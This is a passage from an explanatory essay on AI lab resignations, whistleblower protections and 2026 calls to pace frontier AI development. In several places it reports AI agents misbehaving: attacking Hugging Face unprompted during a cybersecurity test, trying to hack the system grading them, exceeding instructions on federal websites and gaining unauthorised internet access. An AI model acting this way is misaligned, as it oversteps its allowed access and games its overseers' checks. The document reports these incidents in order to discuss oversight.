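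"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also urged other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026)).

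Coxon revealed little about what Anthropic had done. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. Forlini (2026) complained that he had not answered the most important question, which was what anyone should do about it.

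Anthropic also lost little internal criticism when Coxon left, because he was new and his job was to make models more capable. His departure slightly slowed the work he objected to until the company replaced him.

His resignation was unusual because of the response from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, going by the posts' identification numbers. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from existing models low, according to Ground News' *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (2026).

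A few hours after Hubinger posted, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports a flood of messages inside the company too.

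Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction and don't know how to prevent it. But Hubinger did not endorse the charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, a distinction many readers probably missed. His remark about the company trying its best suggests he disagreed with the charge.

By 10 September Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's reply 41 million, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). X counts a view each time it shows somebody the post, so the number of people who read it was much smaller. Politicians noticed too, and within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon posted, so the post did not prompt it. Dario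 Amodei published his call for slower development within the week, while President Trump resisted a slowdown and attacked Anthropic, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026).

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson's criticism came a month later and was more specific. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). He left in late September and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October.

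OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports this argument and one of his examples, in which OpenAI's AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices, so he didn't expect better staff or a new rule to solve the problem.

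Unlike Coxon, Robinson proposed a remedy, which is to run AI companies more like nuclear power plants, "with layers of redundancy", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) includes passages copied from a news report in which Robinson adds that AI companies don't know how to do this but other people do. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because nuclear engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, whereas OpenAI often learns what a model can do by testing it. But OpenAI could at least test models behind better barriers.

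OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, which doesn't address his objection that the company fixes problems after they appear. According to Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that he had left and said he had also worked on policy planning. The headline calls him the head of the safety systems team, which seems to inflate his position.

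Matias (2026), a researcher, called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knew, and thought the public should take notice when such a person decides that a problem can't be solved from inside. Pragmatism makes a resignation more informative, because someone who objects to everything would have left sooner.

When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone who knew how it had judged the risks of a dozen launches. Around the same time, it dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The company said it was not punishing them for raising safety concerns, and TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Still, OpenAI had four fewer safety staff to argue about the next launch.

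Robinson's complaint about sprinting from launch to launch resembles what Leike wrote more than two years earlier. OpenAI had gained a new safety committee in the meantime, but the 2024 departures had evidently not changed what bothered both men most.

### Why were some departures noticed?

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's audience with those of people who left earlier. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

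| Who left | Position | Views of the announcement | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of Superalignment | 6.1 million | Six months after the fight over Altman |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards researcher | About 1 million in 48 hours | Public opinion was just turning against data centres |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher for four months | 159 million in two days | After several hacking incidents, and with senior colleagues agreeing in public |

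Neither seniority nor strength of evidence explains the difference, since Coxon was the least senior of the three and Leike had the best evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to invent modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, but even he didn't set off a comparable political reaction.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was readier to listen in 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres quickly was not a good thing. They were thinking more about electricity bills than extinction, but people who already dislike an industry will more readily believe that it is dangerous. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to AI itself, because the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had made the technology look powerful enough to be frightening.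 Newton, who writes about AI for a living, admits that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first because he had heard it all before.

Luck probably mattered too. Lichtenberg borrows the term "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for the process in which a claim seems more plausible each time it is repeated, so more people repeat it. A small accident may start a cascade, and it can spread a true warning or a false one. The 159 million views are therefore no evidence that Coxon was right. They are also a poor guide for the next researcher considering resignation, who is more likely to get Sharma's audience than Coxon's.

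### Staying and speaking

Hubinger had given similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill us would do so. Few people outside the field paid attention until he replied to Coxon, so staying and speaking out had not achieved much by itself.

Hubinger's reply nevertheless made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's defenders could have dismissed Coxon as a new recruit who barely knew the company, but it was harder to say that of Hubinger, who was in charge of the research. Many people took Hubinger's words for fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Coxon was harder to suspect of that motive because he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

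Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice. In this case the two helped each other, and safety work suffered little because the people doing it kept their jobs and the person who left was not one of them. If Hubinger had resigned as well, he might have had an even larger audience for a few days, but Anthropic would have lost the head of its alignment research. He also kept the access that will let him say later whether the company has found a plan.

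Some readers drew a harsher conclusion from Hubinger's decision to stay. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation. It does look strange to keep working for a company after saying this about its product. Hubinger's position makes sense only if his research reduces the risk by more than his presence adds to it by helping Anthropic compete. Carlsmith had to answer the same question before he joined.

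A critic who leaves can sometimes return with more power. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, which gave him a director's vote that he never had as a researcher. He wrote that without much better alignment, he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

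Investors responded less to the warnings than politicians did. Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

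## What protects insiders who disclose danger?

Jacob Coxon's post contained opinions and hardly any confidential information. An employee who reveals a test result or an internal memo risks losing their job and shares, and perhaps being sued, and American law offers little protection. Most whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers AI researchers fear are legal.

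*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this gap with the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. New York is one of the few states that also protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

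### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for leaking. He had earlier written a memo arguing that the company's defences against theft by foreign governments were far too weak, and he shared it with board members after a security incident. By his account, the company warned him for sharing it and later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

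Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can often find a confidentiality rule the critic has broken, but some critics really do leak.

A month later the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Sam Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. OpenAI dropped the clause within days and released most former employees from their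 non-disparagement agreements.

The threat was powerful partly because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Employees could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale, so even those who kept their shares had reason to stay on good terms with it. A stock-market listing like Anthropic's weakens the company's hold, since people can eventually sell to anyone.

According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the SEC, the American stock market regulator, to investigate OpenAI. Their complaint, which became public that July, alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up SEC rewards for tips and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to impose agreements that obstruct reports to the agency, even if nobody is silenced. In fiscal year 2024, one company paid an $18 million penalty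 for breaking the rule.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested equity.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
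- Companies would support open criticism and let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and rivals could read whatever the employee disclosed. The signatories agreed that staff should try a proper internal process first, but complained that no such process existed.

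### California's law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

Before SB 53, California already protected every employee who reported violations of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 made this protection much more useful by turning some voluntary safety promises into legal duties. A large developer now has to follow its own published safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about its handling of catastrophic risks. Staff can therefore report a broken safety promise as a violation of the law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counts this as SB 53's major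 success.

Only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a danger that breaks no law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and that it comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision.

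SB 53's threshold for protection is very high. The Hugging Face break-in apparently fell far short of it, so the law might not have protected even a covered employee who predicted the attack exactly. The law is also unclear about who is covered. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

Covered employees may report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A member of Congress might not count as a federal authority, and a journalist doesn't. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A channel like this could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they depended on Altman for information about safety.

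If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and needs to show only that the disclosure contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Damages from a lawsuit could be much higher, so they are the more serious deterrent. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should show whether anybody uses the law.

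### European and federal protection

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable models, has its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office should say what it has done about a report within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

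When the European Commission opened its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025, users had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Directive covers a wider range of people than California's law, including contractors and suppliers' staff. It also protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

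But most frontier researchers work in the United States or Britain. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), compared the EU's position to that of American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a file, but the office can't stop an American company from firing the researcher. The Directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's London staff either, though a 1998 British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety.

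Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill with similar protections, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then sue for their job back, double back pay and damages, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

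The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, but the employee would also have to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and that a company could point to any response, however superficial. They also want the bill to mention equity, since it is unclear whether taking back shares would count as retaliation. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the maximum would be at least $5 million, compared with California's $10,000.

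The federal bill would also make confidentiality agreements unenforceable once someone had made a protected disclosure. That would do little for an employee who is still deciding whether to speak and doesn't know the agreement would be unenforceable. SB 53 is stronger here because it forbids companies from making such agreements with covered employees.

As of early December 2026, the federal proposal is not law. The original bill was still in its Senate committee in June, when Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. At that point the two chambers still had to agree on a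 final text.

A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections, but it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). If the freeze suspended SB 53's safety duties, employees in California would have fewer violations to report, so the draft could remove some existing protection even as it adds new protections.

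### A test that managers cut short

A hypothetical example shows how these laws differ. A large lab promises in its safety framework to spend four weeks testing whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Managers stop the test after one week to meet a launch date, and the lab publishes a report that describes the test as complete. Someone working on the project learns that it was cut short.

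The lab has broken its own framework and probably made a false statement, so in California any employee can safely tell the attorney general. If the framework had never promised four weeks of testing, and the report had accurately said the test lasted one week, the lab would have broken no state law. An engineer on another team would then lose protection, and a safety researcher would keep it only with good reason to believe that the model could cause a catastrophe. The researcher might lack evidence for that belief because managers stopped the test that would have provided it.

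The table compares the laws for four people who might find out.

| Who finds out | California, if the lab broke its framework | California, if it broke no law | EU, if it breached the AI Act | Proposed federal act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher | Protected | Only with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | Protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company's response was inadequate |
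| Engineer on another team | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Same as for the safety researcher |
| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Not protected | Protected | Same as for the safety researcher |
| Outside evaluator with no paid contract | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| Whom they can safely tell | Government agencies and managers | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues who can investigate | The employer and regulators, and the press as a last resort | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

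The protections in the European column cover only people whose jobs come under EU law. The entries in the federal column are the same whether or not the lab broke its framework, because the bill counts only violations of federal law. Outside evaluators have the least protection in the United States, even though they may have run the test and know more about it than anyone else.

If the lab is listed on a stock exchange, its staff may also have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act protects employees of listed companies, and of those companies' contractors, if they report fraud against shareholders. Someone at Anthropic could now try to use it, but would need to argue that the false report misled investors.

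### The companies' own channels

An employee who discovers the shortened test might prefer to start with the company's own reporting system. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. The other companies were slower, and *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, the 2025 announcement of a campaign by AIWI, counted five out of six that had not published theirs. One company, which The Information did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. xAI explained that its policy was private because it applied only to its own employees (Future of Life Institute (2025)). Anthropic later said it would publish its policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

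The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies in November 2025. Three companies scored high on AI-specific provisions, such as protection for staff who report that the company has broken its safety framework, and the other five scored zero. None of the eight earned a point for properly training staff to use its whistleblowing system or for having outsiders audit it. Some zeros may only mean that a company kept its policy private.

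A published policy doesn't guarantee an independent investigation. OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, whose lawyers would defend the company if a complaint went further. The 2025 campaign also drew on interviews in which many current and former lab staff said they didn't know, understand or trust their employer's system. "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures," one said. These interviews can't show how common the distrust is, since people with grievances may be more eager to talk. AIWI has invited employees of six labs to take an anonymous survey and promised to publish a report.

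### What happens after a dismissal

A recent case shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI had promoted to a leadership role, is suing the company and its parent SpaceX. He says that the co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his argument that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.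 He probably framed his concern about AI in terms of unlawful acts because SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, and California's older law protected him only if he had reported something illegal.

The Exxon case lasted much longer. In April 2019 Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, two computational scientists, told the company's human resources department that a financial filing exaggerated the production and value of certain wells. According to Proskauer's *OSHA Orders Company to Reinstate Whistleblowers*, the Wall Street Journal asked Exxon in August 2020 to comment on an article it was preparing. Exxon dismissed both scientists late that year. They filed a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates such complaints.

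In October 2022 OSHA ordered Exxon to reinstate the two scientists immediately and pay them more than $800,000 (OSHA's *US Department of Labor orders ExxonMobil to reinstate terminated employees* (2022)). Exxon said the dismissals were unrelated to what it called their "ill-founded concerns". It filed an objection and ignored the reinstatement order while the case continued. The scientists asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order, but in April 2023 the court ruled that it had no power to do so. By October 2024, four years after their dismissal, they had still not been reinstated, and an appeals court also refused to enforce the order. It ruled that they had lost the right to seek enforcement when they left the Labor Department's process to bring a separate lawsuit (Proskauer's *Third Circuit Refuses to Enforce Preliminary Reinstatement Order Issued by OSHA*).

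Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who reasonably believe what they report, so even if Gulden and Burch were wrong about the wells, that alone would not have justified firing them. They may have been wrong, since the SEC took no action against Exxon and a judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit with similar claims for lack of evidence (ACFE Insights' *ExxonMobil Ordered to Reinstate Whistleblowers, Pay $800K Following OSHA Investigation* (2022)).

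The federal AI bill could cause similar delays, because it would also send complaints to the Labor Department first. SB 53 lets an employee ask a state court for a temporary order as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If judges grant such orders, an AI researcher in California could be back at work before a case like Exxon's reached its first ruling.

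### Can insiders raise the alarm in time?

Some people take jobs at AI labs so they can warn the world if something goes badly wrong. Opponents of joining have three doubts about this plan.

New recruits may never see the important evidence, because labs fear leaks and are likely to restrict their most sensitive results to senior staff, especially as the stakes rise. Anthropic's decision in July 2026 to guarantee only 200 people access to its full risk reports supports this concern. Some senior staff already say in private that they would speak up, so another junior employee adds little to the chance of disclosure. But junior staff run many of the tests and would know if a manager stopped one.

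An insider may also get only one chance to disclose a danger, because managers can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work even if the law prevents a dismissal. The insider therefore has a reason to save the warning until the danger is greatest, and may wait too long, like the officials in Thomson's effectiveness trap. Anonymous channels help because an insider can use them more than once. But LawAI thinks companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people can use the channel. Evan Hubinger kept his job after warning millions of people about extinction, but he gave an opinion and disclosed no secrets.

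Finally, outsiders might not recognise the alarm. There may be no single moment when AI becomes dangerous, and a result that frightens researchers might mean little to a politician. But a broken promise is easier to understand than a technical danger. In the invented example, the attorney general doesn't need to know whether the model could help make a weapon, only that the lab promised four weeks and stopped after one. However, labs write their own frameworks, and staff have fewer breaches to report if their lab promises less. California at least requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

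## Did the 2026 call for a slower pace work?

In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies spoke out together in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and some of their bosses joined them. Whistleblower laws matter less to such a group than to an employee who has to speak alone. The letter had 1,171 signatories by 29 July, and others signed later. It began the largest test so far of insider influence at the labs.

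### What the staff asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They wanted companies and governments to be able to slow down together later if they had to, but did not ask their employers to stop or slow down.

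Senior people could easily support such a modest request. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Google's staff had earlier asked their chief executive to give up Project Maven, and some of them resigned. The 2026 signatories did not threaten to leave, so they gave their employers no new reason to fear losing them.

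They addressed the government because they thought competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so the companies might need the government's help to agree on a slowdown. John Schulman of Thinking Machines still wanted the labs to start designing such an agreement before the government got involved.

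The signatories had different speeds in mind. Gao compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought people had to slow it down to survive. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes another signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

During his 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, Michael Trazzi had already asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. The staff asked for something less definite, the tools that would make such a promise workable.

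### The summer's incidents

An event that became public the same month alarmed people more. During a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

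OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In August it also said it would slow development of Astra, its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns.

Anthropic had less serious incidents of its own, in tests for which it had deliberately removed Claude's usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also stopped work on new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Axios also noted that neither lab was stopping. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had begun moving the engineers in April, three months before the staff's letter.

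Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune these temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and companies were still deciding case by case when to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

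Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense when campaigners asked for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers could use the extra time to study it. He believed that even a year or two more, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

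1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

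The first step is meant to make the second believable. A company is more likely to slow down if it knows its rivals are too, but it can't inspect their training runs. Evaluators inside every company could confirm that each was keeping to the agreement without revealing its trade secrets to the others. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Other leaders agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Sam Altman endorsed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators to OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he also had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, a major customer of his data centres. According to Stephanie Chan of Google, who commented on the July letter, Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down before the essay appeared. None of the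 three endorsements committed a company to a particular speed.

### OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord

Two weeks later OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company had disclosed hours earlier that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Lotz instead attributes the pause to an internal model that had gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. In October it announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

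Gao was too pessimistic about short pauses. OpenAI, a leading lab, had stopped some training by itself twice in three months, while its rivals remained free to continue. But it also decided alone how long each pause should last and which safeguards were good enough.

President Trump did not want a slowdown. He agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he gathered technology leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent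 board oversight.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it has no legal force. The White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In effect, the companies had promised a version of Amodei's first step without the second, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

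### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The first team of embedded evaluators came from METR, the nonprofit that had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wanted evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess.

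*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

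METR began an assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

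METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with a clear definition of success. The true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It could not publish most of its reasons because Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants a slower race, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

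In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. People who owned no shares had looked at private evidence and reached a somewhat less reassuring conclusion than the company had. This is a small example of the comparison that could help detect co-optation.

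*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because its evaluators are not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre alongside some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

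### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November until at least January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees had moved to safety projects from teams that make models more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to hold Anthropic to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

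METR's estimate makes it possible to judge the size of this delay. If a company now improves its models *s* times as fast as it used to, then to fall back to its old yearly progress it would have to stand still for

52 × (1 − 1/s) weeks a year.

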